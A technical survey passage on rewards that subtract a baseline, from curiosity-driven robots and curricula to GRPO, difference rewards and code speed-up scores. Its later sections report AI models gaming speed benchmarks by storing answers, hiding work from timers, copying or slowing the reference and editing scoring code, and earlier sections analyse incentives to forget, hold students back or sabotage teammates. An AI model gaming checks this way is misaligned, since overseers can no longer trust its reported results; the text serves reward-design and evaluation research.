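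Oudeyer and colleagues first tested IAC on a simulated robot that could drive around and make sounds. Depending on a sound's pitch, a toy moved at random, jumped to the robot, or stayed still, in which case the robot's driving determined its distance from the toy. The robot had to predict that distance. It tried everything for about 250 steps, then concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump, which were easy to predict, and later on those that made it stay still. It mostly avoided the sounds that made the toy move at random. After IAC first split the robot's experience into two regions, the error fell sharply in the region with the easy sounds and rose in the other. Error averages inherited from before the split would produce both changes, so the robot's first preference may not have been due to learning alone.

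Across 100 simulations, IAC learned the harder part of this world about 2.6 times as fast as random choice. In a typical run, it also overtook a robot that sought out the largest errors. These comparisons did not include Kaplan and Oudeyer's earlier rule, so they don't show how often robots with that rule switch back and forth.

### The robot on the play mat

The playground experiment used a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with toys it could bite or bash with a paw. It could also turn its head, and it sensed whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth, or faced something swinging. It was not programmed with the fact that biting works only in the direction of something bitable. In a typical run, it spent a period just looking around, then bit and bashed in all directions, and only later directed its bites and bashes at the right toys.

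A run with the real robot took most of a day, so Oudeyer and colleagues recorded several thousand of its actions, trained a model of the play mat on them, and ran 200 simulated experiments. In every simulated run, the robot had a period when it often succeeded in biting one toy, and in 78% of runs it had a period when it often hit the other. In 34% it went through the complete sequence, from looking around to undirected and then directed attempts at both skills. No one had programmed these skills as goals, so the results are good evidence that learning progress can organize a robot's practice.

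It is weaker evidence that the reward is hard to exploit, because the set-up gave the robot few ways to exploit it. The toys came to rest after every action, so the robot could not leave them in a worse state and gain reward from that later. Its predictors relied on the most similar stored examples, so they did not forget what they had learned.

Regional comparison also lets the robot manufacture one kind of setback. It can start an activity it is bad at without losing reward, because errors in other regions don't enter the comparison. Suppose the error in each activity starts at 1 and every hour of practice halves it. The first hour of any activity earns a reward of 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125. If there is always another new activity, the robot earns most by spending one hour on each, and its error never falls below 0.5 in any of them. With only three activities, it would have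 to come back to each and would eventually master all three. Whether this behaviour does harm therefore depends on the supply of easy new activities. The designer can't simply penalize it, because a curious robot is supposed to look for things it can't yet do.

### Old and new predictor on the same history

Schmidhuber's 1991 method avoids false comparisons more directly. It measures the learner's error on one situation before and after the learner experiences it, so only the learner has changed between the two measurements. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that a single experience is a noisy measure and that the method suits only slow learners. A learner that memorizes an event after one exposure will have no error when tested on it again, so even a random event would look like progress.

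Schmidhuber later extended the test to everything the learner has seen. A predictor that anticipates its observations well can store them in fewer bits, so he called the measure compression progress:

reward = bits the old predictor needs − bits the new predictor needs

Both predictors have to encode the same stored history. Switching activities doesn't change the predictor, so it earns no reward by itself. Memorizing noise also earns no reward if the count includes the bits needed to store the predictor.

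Deliberate forgetting is harder to rule out, because the agent's history grows between forgetting and relearning. If the history stayed the same, the loss from forgetting would exactly cancel the gain from relearning. Suppose an agent has stored 100 observations and needs 1 bit for each. It degrades its predictor so that each takes 3 bits, and loses 200 bits of reward. It then makes ten more observations, which also take 3 bits each, and restores the predictor. This saves 2 bits on each of 110 observations, so the agent gains 220. The net gain of 20 comes from the ten new observations, which would have taken only 1 bit each if the agent had not forgotten.

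Discounting reduces the net reward from forgetting and relearning. If the agent forgets, makes one observation at each of the next ten steps, and then relearns, the net reward is positive only when the discount factor γ is above about 0.991. Testing both predictors on a fixed set of observations removes the net reward entirely, because the loss and the gain then cover the same data. Using the average number of bits per observation also removes it in this example, but not in general. An agent could forget a skill when that skill applies to a tenth of the history and relearn it when it applies to half, gaining more than it lost.

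The agent also has to be able to forget on purpose. It may not need a special action for this, because neural networks often lose skills they have stopped practising.

### Rewarding falls as well as rises

*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that controlled a simulated robot arm with two cubes on a table. It learned four kinds of task, or modules: reaching a point, pushing a cube, lifting a cube to a target, and stacking one cube on the other. The program regularly tested itself and measured its competence in each module by its recent success rate. It then chose modules by absolute learning progress, the size of the change in competence in either direction, so forgetting a module also made the program more likely to practice it.

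If competence falls from 0.8 to 0.3 and returns to 0.8, absolute progress adds up to 1.0, while staying at 0.8 earns 0. A planning agent rewarded for absolute progress would therefore have an incentive to forget and relearn.

Colas and colleagues count falls on purpose. With signed progress, a module the arm was forgetting would have a negative score, and the program would practise it least just when it needed practice most. Their program instead chooses module i with probability

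ε/N + (1 − ε) × |LPᵢ| / (sum of |LP| over all modules)

where LP is learning progress, N is the number of modules, and ε is the share of choices made at random. Suppose ε is 0.4 and competence has recently risen by 0.3 in one of four modules, fallen by 0.1 in another, and stayed the same in the rest. The program then chooses the rising module 55% of the time, the falling one 25%, and the other two 10% each.

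In one run, the arm mastered lifting, then began to fail at it after about 80,000 attempts, apparently because it had been training on other modules. This decline raised its absolute progress in lifting, so the program chose lifting more often, and the skill came back. Colas and colleagues could not trigger forgetting at will, so they tested the same response with a sensor fault that shifted the arm's perception of one cube after 237,500 attempts. The arm's success at pushing that cube collapsed. Programs that used absolute progress recovered 95% of their earlier performance within 43,000 attempts, whereas programs that chose modules at random needed 78,000. Each figure comes from ten trials, and the difference is large enough to trust.

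The program did not seem to produce setbacks in order to gain reward from them, and its design explains why. The arm gets no reward for progress. It receives 0 when it has met its current goal and −1 when it hasn't, so failing on purpose lowers its reward. The part that chooses modules responds to progress, but only to the latest measurement. To exploit that measure, it would have to neglect a module now so that the skill would decay and the module would become worth choosing later, and it cannot account for such delayed effects.

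Neglect can still happen without planning. A mastered module shows no progress, so it gets little practice and decays. The decay draws practice back to the module, and it recovers. The forgetting in that one run fits this pattern. The random share of choices limits the decay by giving every module some practice. A chooser trained to maximize total absolute progress over a long period would have an incentive to let skills decay, so designers should use absolute progress to direct practice and competence to judge the result.

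Absolute progress can also bring back the noise trap. If a task succeeds half the time by luck and each competence estimate averages 50 tests, two successive estimates differ by about 0.08 on average, which looks like steady progress. Signed differences would average zero. The distracting tasks that Colas and colleagues added don't test this weakness, because they involved cubes the arm could not reach and it nearly always failed at them.

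### A bonus for knowledge that forgetting cannot exploit

Lidayan and colleagues analyse curiosity by treating everything an agent has observed so far as part of its state. The value of that state has two parts. The value of opportunity is the return the agent could expect from its physical position if it had learned nothing. The value of information is how much its observations add to that return. Watching a random television adds nothing, because it doesn't help the agent get a higher return elsewhere. A reward for prediction error fails in this case because the error stays high anyway. By this standard, the robot that spends an hour on every new activity makes real progress, but the progress has little value.

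They then apply the potential-based form to the agent's history h:

bonus = γΦ(hₜ) − Φ(hₜ₋₁)

The potential Φ might be the number of different places the agent has visited. Lidayan and colleagues prove that a bonus based on such a potential never changes which learning algorithm is best, if we judge algorithms by all the reward they earn while learning. Designers usually care more about an agent's final behaviour, and the same paper proves that the bonus can't make a worse final policy look better, as long as Φ has an upper limit and never falls.

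A quantity that never falls and has an upper bound must eventually level off. From then on, the bonus is −(1 − γ)Φ at every step whatever the agent does, so it no longer favours one behaviour over another.

The agent's highest competence so far on a fixed test meets these conditions, unlike its current competence, which falls when it forgets. A designer could therefore use the highest competence as the potential to reward learning without rewarding relearning, but this wouldn't help the agent recover a lost skill. Like other potential-based rewards, this one can only supplement a task's own reward. Lidayan and colleagues tried their form of bonus on a simple gambling problem and on *Mountain Car*, a simulation in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. They report better exploration in *Mountain Car* without reward hacking.

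### Teachers whose student starts afresh

In a teacher-student curriculum, one program chooses or writes tasks and another practises on them. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, made both from the same small language model. They collected mathematics problems that the model had failed 128 times out of 128, which left ordinary training with almost no successes to reinforce. The teacher, which never sees these problems, writes sets of 64 easier questions with answers. A copy of the student trains briefly on each set, and the teacher earns

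accuracy of the trained student − accuracy of the student before training

on a sample of the hard problems. If the student solved one of 64 before and three afterwards, the set earns about 0.03. Sundaram and colleagues average this over four copies of the student to reduce noise.

The student returns to its earlier state after every round, so the teacher can't gain reward by confusing the student and then repairing the damage. A set of questions that confused the student would bring a negative reward, and the next round would start with no damage to repair.

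Because the reset discards the student's improvement, however, the teacher can earn the same reward repeatedly. To let the student advance, the system promotes it when the average reward over recent rounds exceeds 0.01. The student trained on the best set then becomes the new starting point, and later sets have to improve on it. A far-sighted teacher would benefit from avoiding promotion, since large gains would raise the starting point and make further rewards harder to get. By improving the student by 0.009 in each of 200 rounds, it could collect 1.8 in total without moving the starting point.

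The training method gives the teacher no incentive to keep later rounds easy, because it credits each set only with its own reward, compared with the other sets from the same round. The teacher also gets the same instructions every time and no information about the student's current level, which would make careful pacing difficult.

The main measurements would also have exposed a teacher that held its student back. Sundaram and colleagues trained fresh students on the hard problems together with the questions that had led to promotions, then tested these students on hard problems held out from all training. They counted a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts was right.

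| Training | Problems from the MATH set | Problems from the HARP set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| Hard problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Plus questions from a teacher rewarded for moderate difficulty | 14.1% | 9.6% |
| Plus questions that led to promotions | 18.9% | 12.3% |

These are levels of accuracy on a fixed test, so a low starting point could not inflate them. The promoted questions helped more than the other teacher's questions, even though only about a third of them had fully correct answers, compared with over half of the other teacher's. Teachers trained without promotion also did worse, so letting the student advance seems worth the added complexity.

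The teacher in the third row received a higher reward the more often the student failed, provided the student sometimes succeeded. That reward contains no improvement term, but it can give a teacher a stronger incentive to keep its student weak than a reward for progress does. Sundaram and colleagues did not report teachers keeping students weak, but they found that these teachers became repetitive and that one of the three produced questions that barely helped students.

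### Predicting progress instead of measuring it

Training several students to score every set of questions takes a lot of computation. In *CompassPlay* (2026), a reimplementation of Sundaram and colleagues' method took 109 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor) to run 20 rounds. Each round trained 16 students to score 256 tasks. The rewards took only two to four values, so the teacher could learn little about which individual tasks were good.

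The paper's own method predicts progress without training the student. For each proposed task, it computes the gradient, the direction in which a small training step would change the student's parameters. It does the same for a set of reference problems and rewards the teacher according to how closely the two directions agree. On programming tests, this gave an average accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 56.9% for a reward based on difficulty. A full run of 200 rounds took 95 GPU-hours.

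The reward uses only the gradients' directions. A version that also used their lengths would estimate the size of the improvement, but gradients can get longer when a student is worse at a task, so a teacher might get more reward for a weak student. A long gradient can also raise the score without pointing in a better direction, which is why *CompassPlay* drops the lengths. In a single comparison, the version without lengths led to better students.

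Rewarding predicted progress can also lead a teacher to copy. In an experiment on proving theorems, the teacher saw a theorem the student had already proved and had to write a new one. The proof of the theorem it saw also served as the reference whose gradient the new theorem had to match, so the surest way to score well was to write the same theorem again. Training on a copy would have helped with the reference theorem, but the student could already prove it. After 75 rounds, 96% of the eligible proposals were close copies, many with only the names changed. Under the difficulty reward, copying had fallen below 1%. Multiplying the predicted-progress reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original suppressed the copying.

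### Tutors that talk to their student

A tutor that talks to its student could try to lower the baseline by confusing the student before a first test. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, prevent this by testing first. Their student is a language model that training never changes. Before any conversation, they measure how often it solves a mathematics problem. The tutor then helps it with a similar problem, and a second test measures its success on the first one. The tutor's reward is

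(success after − success before) / (1 − success before)

when the student improves, and the plain difference when it gets worse. The tutor can't affect the first score, so for any one problem a higher score on the second test always earns more, as it would under a level objective.

The formula weighs gains more heavily than losses. If the student starts at 0.8, a rise to 0.9 gives a reward of 0.5, but a fall to 0.7 gives −0.1. A tutor that caused each of these half the time would average 0.2 without raising the student's average score. Chance also inflates the reward. Because the second score comes from 16 attempts, random variation alone would earn a useless tutor about 0.05 with a student that starts at 0.5. This may be one reason the reward distinguished poorly between tutors. Some gave away the solution in more than 80% of conversations and still earned 0.13 or 0.14, while capable ones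 earned between 0.19 and 0.29. Macina and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the student's own attempts.

They worried most that the tutor would exploit the reward by giving away the solution. They hid the tutor's words during the second test, so the student could use only what it had written itself. Giving away the solution then no longer helped the tutor, but it wasn't penalized either. Without any further rule, the tutor gave away the solution in 61% of conversations and earned a progress reward of 0.23. With a penalty for doing so, the figures were 31% and 0.25. Each version was trained only once, but the difference in behaviour is large, while the rewards for progress barely differed.

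After the same training, the largest tutor stopped asking students to work independently, because the benefits of independent work come over many problems and its reward covered only a single conversation.

A tutor who kept the same pupil across lessons could earn more if the pupil forgot each lesson, an incentive this design rules out. Suppose the pupil takes a test before and after every lesson, and the score rises from 0.5 to 0.8 each time but falls back to 0.5 by the next lesson. The tutor earns 0.3 every time, while a tutor whose pupil remembers the lessons earns 0.3 once and then has less left to teach. The remedy, as with the warehouse's night crew, is to compare each lesson's final test with the previous lesson's final test.

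## Differences that an action cannot distort

A tutor can't lower a pupil's starting score if the first test comes before the lesson. Training baselines and difference rewards have similar protection, because both subtract a number that the agent's current action can't change.

### Training baselines

Many training methods make each sampled action more likely in proportion to its reward. Suppose a policy goes left 80% of the time, for a reward of 10, and right 20% of the time, for a reward of 12. One parameter controls the choice, and raising it favours left. In the standard set-up, going left changes the parameter by 0.2 times the reward, and going right changes it by −0.8 times the reward. (A small step size multiplies both.)

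| Subtracted from the reward | Change after left | Change after right | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | −9.6 | −0.32 |
| 10.4 after either action | −0.08 | −1.28 | −0.32 |
| 9 after left, 12 after right | 0.2 | 0 | +0.16 |

The policy's average reward is 10.4, and subtracting it does not affect the average change, which still favours the better action. If p is the probability of going left and b is the number subtracted, then

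average change = p(1 − p)[(r_left − b) − (r_right − b)] = p(1 − p)(r_left − r_right)

so b cancels. The baseline only reduces noise. Without it, four samples in five push the policy towards the worse action, and a few large corrections have to outweigh them. With it, the standard deviation of the changes falls from 4.64 to 0.48.

In the last row, the subtracted number depends on the action, so it doesn't cancel and training favours the worse action. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) gives the general proof for baselines that don't depend on the action and shows why that proof fails when they do.

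### The group average in GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training reasoning models, samples several answers to each question and uses their average reward as the baseline. Each answer is part of that average, so it affects its own baseline. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this is harmless. With G answers,

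reward − group average = (G − 1)/G × (reward − average of the other answers)

Suppose one of four answers is right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Subtracting the average reward of all four gives the right answer a score of 0.75 and each wrong answer −0.25. If the average leaves out the answer being scored, the scores are 1 and about −0.33. Including the answer in its own average therefore shrinks every score by a quarter, which a larger step size can offset.

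GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which does change the objective. When answers are simply right or wrong and groups are large, training maximizes 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so a gain of one percentage point counts 2.3 times as much on a question the model solves 5% or 95% of the time as on one it solves half the time. The function still rises with p, so the model gains nothing by answering worse, but training may concentrate on different questions.

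Dividing by the spread does more harm when the outcome is uncertain. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that it biases a model towards overconfident predictions. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model samples two forecasts, 80% and 90%. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The 90% forecast scores 0.12 more if the event happens and 0.69 less if it doesn't, so on average it scores 0.04 less. Dividing by the spread makes both gaps the same size. The 90% forecast still scores higher four times out of five, but now by as much as it scores lower the fifth time, so training favours it.

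### What each member adds to a team

To replace a team's shared reward, Wolpert and Tumer, in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, looked for individual rewards with two properties. A reward is "factored" if raising it also raises the team's reward, and "learnable" if it depends mainly on the agent's own actions. Difference rewards are factored and usually much more learnable than a shared reward:

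agent's reward = G(z) − G(z with the agent's action replaced by a default)

Here z is the actions of the whole team, and G is the team's reward. When one agent changes its action and the others keep theirs, the subtracted term stays the same, so the agent's reward changes by exactly the same amount as the team's.

Suppose two rovers are observing a site worth 10, and a second observation of the same site adds nothing. Each rover's reward is the team's score minus what the team would score if that rover were absent. The team scores 10, and each rover gets 10 − 10 = 0 because the other would have observed the site anyway. If one rover moves to a site worth 4, the team scores 14 and the rover that moved gets 14 − 10 = 4. Under a selfish reward, which rewards each rover for whatever it observes, that rover would get 4 instead of 10, so both rovers would stay at the first site.

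The choice of default does not affect which action is best. If the default were to go to the second site, the rover would earn −4 for staying and 0 for moving, so moving would still be better by 4. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) makes a similar point about teams of language models. Deleting an agent measures the value of its presence, not of a particular message, but this shifts the credit for all the agent's possible messages by the same amount. This matters only when designers compare credit between agents or between decisions.

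In *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-Rover Systems*, Agogino and Tumer compared difference rewards with a shared reward and a selfish one. They used simulated rovers that had 15 steps to observe scattered sites, first with ten rovers and later with thirty. Difference rewards did best in all three scenarios and outperformed the shared reward by up to 600%. With ten rovers and fixed sites, rovers given the selfish reward learned faster at first than those given the shared reward, but they soon stopped improving and were overtaken. The selfish reward did especially badly with thirty rovers, probably because it drew them to valuable sites that others were already observing.

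### Averaging over the agent's own choices

Difference rewards usually require a simulator and a default action. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) avoids both with a method called COMA, which trains a critic network to estimate the team's return for any combination of actions. Each agent's credit is the estimate for what the team did, minus the average estimate over the actions that agent might have taken, weighted by their probabilities under its policy. Suppose the critic estimates a return of 10 if a rover stays and 14 if it moves, and the rover stays 75% of the time. The average is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 14 = 11, so staying gets a credit of −1 and moving gets 3. The average depends on the agent's policy but not on the action it sampled, so subtracting it doesn't change the expected policy gradient.

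Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on battles in the video game *StarCraft*, where each unit was a separate agent with a limited view. They compared it with a version that replaced this baseline with a general estimate of how good the situation was. COMA won more often in all four scenarios, by 4 to 10 percentage points. In battles between teams of five marines, it won 81% of the time, against 71% for the other version. The confidence intervals overlap in three of the scenarios, but COMA's lead in all four suggests that the baseline helps.

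Researchers now apply the same idea to teams of language models. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained a "Thinker" that writes out reasoning and a "Solver" that gives the final answer. The Thinker's reward is based on the team's result minus the Solver's result when working alone. Because the Solver produces its solo answer without seeing the Thinker's text, the Thinker can't lower the solo result by writing something misleading.

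In the main experiments, the method raised accuracy on one set of mathematics problems by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward, for all four models. Results on other sets were mixed. On a set of competition problems, one model gained 10 points and another lost 12.5. The method also used more computation, so the evidence for it is modest.

Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, help explain such results. They prove that subtracting any baseline that does not depend on an agent's own output gives the same average update as a shared reward, so the subtraction can help only by reducing noise. Larger teams have more noise to remove. In their experiments, agents in teams of nine learned clearly faster with a contribution reward than with a shared one, but the authors detected no difference in teams of three.

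### When earlier actions move the comparison

The guarantee covers a single choice, but over several steps an agent can change the conditions in which its teammates would have had to work without it.

Suppose rover A can break rover B's camera while both are at the site worth 10. On later steps, A observes the site and the team still earns 10. If the formula removes only A's current action, B's camera stays broken in the comparison and the team would earn nothing. A therefore gets 10 per step for observations that B could have made with a working camera.

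| What A does first | Team's later reward per step | A's reward if the comparison removes only its current action | A's reward if the comparison removes all its actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the site | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves to the site worth 4 | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| Breaks B's camera | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With the first formula, A does best by breaking the camera, although the team would earn more if A moved. The second formula removes this incentive by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if A had been absent from the start. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* uses this stronger comparison, which replaces everything the agent influences, called its "effect set". It is harder to compute because the designer has to know how the other agents would have behaved in a different history. Side-effect penalties that compare the world with one in which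 the agent did nothing involve the same choice between comparisons.

Moghaddasi's wildfire simulator replays one step at a time, so it has the weaker protection. A firefighting unit could in principle let a small fire spread, lose a little credit, and later get more credit for containing a large one. If any units did this, the harm did not outweigh the benefits of difference rewards.

Agogino and Tumer's rovers also received the sum of separate comparisons. In one scenario, each observation reduced a site's value, so an early visit lowered what other rovers could have earned there later. Difference rewards still did best. In *QUICR-Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Agogino and Tumer later extended the comparison over several steps and got significantly better results on a traffic problem than with single-step difference rewards.

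COMA handles delayed effects through credit assignment. Its critic estimates the team's whole future return, and each action gets credit only for how it compares with the alternatives available when it was chosen. If the critic is accurate, breaking B's camera gets no credit for making A indispensable later.

Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, credit an action with the difference rewards from all later steps. Each difference reward is the team reward minus its average over the agent's possible actions at that step. In their proof, they treat the sum of these averages as independent of the agent's current action, but it includes averages at later states, which that action can change.

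The formula makes the agent shortsighted rather than destructive. In any later state, the difference between the agent's result and its own policy's average is zero in expectation, so the later terms add only noise and each action gets credit only for its immediate effect. A rover that mends or breaks a teammate's camera gets no credit or blame for how this affects later observations. The method still outperformed several others in tests, particularly with many agents, so delayed effects may have mattered little there.

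### Pay relative to rivals

Subtracting a rival's actual result offers no such protection, even within a single step, because the agent can lower that result. Suppose each rover earns the value of what it observes minus the value of what the other observes. If rovers A and B are both at the site worth 10, each earns 0. If A blocks B's view, A earns 10 − 0 = 10, although the team gains nothing. If A instead moves to the site worth 4, the team gains 4 but A earns 4 − 10 = −6.

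Economists have studied the same incentive in people. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, survey models in which a contestant can improve the chance of winning by working harder or by harming a rival. If harming a rival is easy enough, it becomes part of the best strategy, and contestants usually target the most able opponent. They cite a Microsoft engineer's account of colleagues openly sabotaging one another's work under a system that ranked employees against their peers. People rarely record sabotage at work, so most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments and sports. A survey of Australian employees found that people helped one another less when their pay depended on relative performance.

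Some ways of training language models create the same incentive. Suppose two models answer a question, and a router shows the user one answer. If only the selected model gets a reward, each model gains by taking selections from the other. In Ben-Gal and Tong's example, the router picks the first model 80% of the time. When both answers are right, the first model earns 0.8 on average, although the user would get a right answer without it. When only the second model is right, the first earns 0, although it blocks a right answer 80% of the time. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the resulting training error equals the effect on the reward taken from competitors.

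GRPO can also turn answers into rivals. Its group average is a safe baseline only if each answer's reward depends on that answer alone. Many newer rewards encourage variety by paying an answer for being different from the others in its group. An answer can then change the others' rewards, and through them its own baseline. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, show that with K answers, the average update follows

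own reward − (effect on the other answers' rewards) / (K − 1)

An answer therefore gets credit for lowering the others' rewards. If there are only two answers and one copies the other, both lose the same variety bonus. These losses cancel in the formula, so the bonus has no effect on training.

They tested this by training a model to answer survey questions with the same mix of opinions as people in a given country. The reward favoured common answers and penalized agreement between samples. With two samples per question, GRPO could respond only to how common an answer was, and the model collapsed onto the majority view. Its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. Their alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward, as a difference reward does, and reduced the error to 0.08. With eight samples, GRPO's error fell only to 0.18, because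 a larger group weakens the incentive to lower the other answers' rewards but still gives an answer no credit for raising them.

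## Scores measured against a reference the agent can lower

Some scores compare an agent's work with a program instead of a rival, and the agent may be able to make that program worse. Engineers who train models to write fast code usually reward

speed-up = old program's time / new program's time

If the old program takes 10 ms and the new one 5 ms, the score is 2. Slowing the old program to 20 ms raises the score to 4, although the new program is no better. Halving the new program's time would also raise the score to 4, but adding a delay takes much less skill than removing one. The score also doesn't penalize the agent for slowing the old program.

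### Three ways to inflate a speed-up

A cheating agent can fake the new result, tamper with the clock, or slow down the old program, which is the reference here. The times in the table are invented.

| What the agent does | Recorded old time | Recorded new time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a program that is twice as fast | 10 ms | 5 ms | 2 |
| Returns a stored answer instead of computing it | 10 ms | 0.1 ms | 100 |
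| Hides four-fifths of the new program's work from the clock | 10 ms | 1 ms | 10 |
| Slows the reference | 20 ms | 5 ms | 4 |

Faking results or corrupting the clock would also raise the score under a level objective that measured only the new program's time. Slowing the reference is baseline manipulation, and it works only because the score compares the new program's time with the reference's.

### Faked results and corrupted clocks

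Most of the reports concern kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. KernelBench, a widely used set of tasks, gives a model a working program written with the PyTorch library and asks for a faster kernel. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model on such tasks with a reward of

0.3 + old time / new time

for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. Under this formula, a copy of the reference earns 1.3, while an original kernel that is correct but half as fast earns only 0.8. In early experiments, smaller models often copied the reference or fell back on it inside their own code. Baronio and colleagues explain that when a model can't write correct kernels, copies may be the only attempts that earn anything, so training reinforces them. They switched to a stronger model and gave 0 to any answer that used PyTorch's ready-made operations.

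In *DR. KERNEL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a fake that is harder to spot, in which a model writes a kernel but never runs it. They found hacks in about 10% of the programs that an earlier, publicly released model wrote for the simplest KernelBench tasks. Their system records which kernels run and rejects any program that runs none. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of hack seen in training, all of which fake the new code. In *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), one program reached a speed-up of 5,309× by storing its earlier result, but only 20× when the inputs changed between runs.

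*CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-measured case of corrupted timing. The researchers rewarded a model for speed-up and found that 82 of its 250 programs had moved work to a part of the processor that the timer did not measure. The reported 18-fold speed-up was entirely artificial. After they corrected the timing and added other safeguards, the average speed-up was 3.12-fold and the median 1.42-fold. The model had also learned to shrink the problem it was supposed to solve.

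Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, used a similar trick when it had to speed up a training program. It moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed section, so the timer measured little more than a lookup. *Reward Hacking*, a page of notes on the model's 2026 system card (Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks), describes the case.

Models also use these tricks outside kernels. Shetty and Jain (2025) checked attempts at GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up real software. A model solves a task if its changes pass the correctness tests and achieve at least 95% of a human expert's speed-up. Using GPT-5 as the judge, they classed an average of 30% of attempts as hacks. In 18% of attempts, the hack also passed the correctness tests, rising to 30% for OpenAI's o3. Most of these hacks were too crude to meet the speed requirement, so between 1% and 5% passed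 the full scoring rule. These figures are estimates because they rely on a language model's verdicts, although Shetty and Jain checked hundreds of verdicts by hand to tune the judge.

METR, an independent evaluator, reported in 2025 that o3 hacked 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes the task with the highest rate, nearly 100%. The model had to make a training script faster while producing almost the same trained model, and it could skip the work by copying the reference's output. Copying the output fakes the new result but does not change the reference's recorded time.

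### A slowed reference

The clearest confirmed case of a slowed reference comes from an experiment in which researchers told the agents to cheat. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had one agent attack a benchmark's scoring program while another repaired each weakness the first found. On one KernelBench task, an attacking agent noticed that it could raise the speed-up ratio by slowing the reference as well as by speeding up its own code. It made the reference do useless work before each timed run and got a reported speed-up of 93,862.

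Agents that could read the scoring code succeeded with this exploit twice. Agents that couldn't read the code never tried the exploit in 49 attempts. The experiment shows that current models can find the exploit, but not that they would choose it without instructions.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives an example in which the agent left the reference program unchanged but edited the benchmark to add 50 ms to that program's recorded time and repeat the measurement fewer times. The agent then reported a speed-up of 5.1, nearly all of which came from the edits. If both programs actually take 12 ms, adding 50 ms to the reference time gives a ratio of 5.2. The published example is reconstructed from patterns that recurred across runs, so it is little evidence of how often agents inflate a reference time.

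Thaman measured how often 13 models used exploits of any kind, without asking them to cheat. The models generally exploited tasks about speed most often. For o3, the rate was 14.5% on speed tasks and between 7.5% and 13.2% on the other three types.

Rates also differed widely between models. In Thaman's tests, all on models from 2025 or earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on tasks of ordinary difficulty, while o3 used them in 11.8% of runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. On harder versions of the same tasks, the two Claude models used them in 1.8% and 1.2% of runs, respectively. These figures cover exploits of every kind and don't count slowed references separately.

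There is strong evidence that agents fake results and corrupt clocks, but little evidence that they slow the reference. One likely reason is that an agent with access to the test usually has easier options. It already controls the new program, and returning a stored answer can raise the score a hundredfold. To slow the old program used as the reference, the agent would first have to find a way to reach it.

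### Weak references without sabotage

A reference can be too slow even if the agent does not interfere with it. In *AutoTuneBench* (2026), one kernel was 10.6 times as fast as the naive program in the starting file but only 2.03 times as fast as a reasonable version of it. The same paper cites a speed-up reported by Sakana, an AI company, that fell from 3.13 to 1.49 under a fairer comparison of the same code.

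The effect can also be small. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on whole applications, checked how much faster the original programs would run with better build settings and no code changes. Using the improved versions as references on nine tasks lowered GPT-6 Astra's score from 50.59% to 48.47%.

In this case, a person chose the reference. An agent that picks or writes its own reference can get the same benefit by choosing a slow one, as the editor does by picking the worst manuscripts. The agent damages nothing, so a check for tampering would not detect this.

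### Scores with two reference points

Some measures compare a result with a lower and an upper reference. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced one in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which they trained strong language models on answers from weaker ones. They wanted to know how much of the strong model's ability such training could bring out, and measured

performance gap recovered = (score − weak) / (strong − weak)

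Here "weak" is the weak model's score, and "strong" is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the weak score is 60, the strong score is 80 and the trained model scores 70, the measure is 10/20, or 0.5. Lowering the weak score to 50 raises the measure to 20/30, or 0.67, with no change in the trained model.

Lowering the upper reference has a similar effect. If the strong score falls from 80 to 75, the measure becomes 10/15, which is also 0.67. A researcher, human or artificial, who runs all three experiments could get this result by putting less effort into training the strong model. The measure is especially sensitive to error when the references are close together. With scores of 78, 79 and 80, underestimating the weak score by one point raises the measure from 0.5 to 0.67.

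In this set-up, however, the weak model is also the teacher, and a worse teacher will probably produce a worse student. If the weak score falls to 50, the trained model has to score above 65 for the measure to exceed 0.5. An agent that lowers the reference therefore bears part of the loss. It could avoid that loss by making the weak model fail only on the test, without worsening the answers it teaches with.

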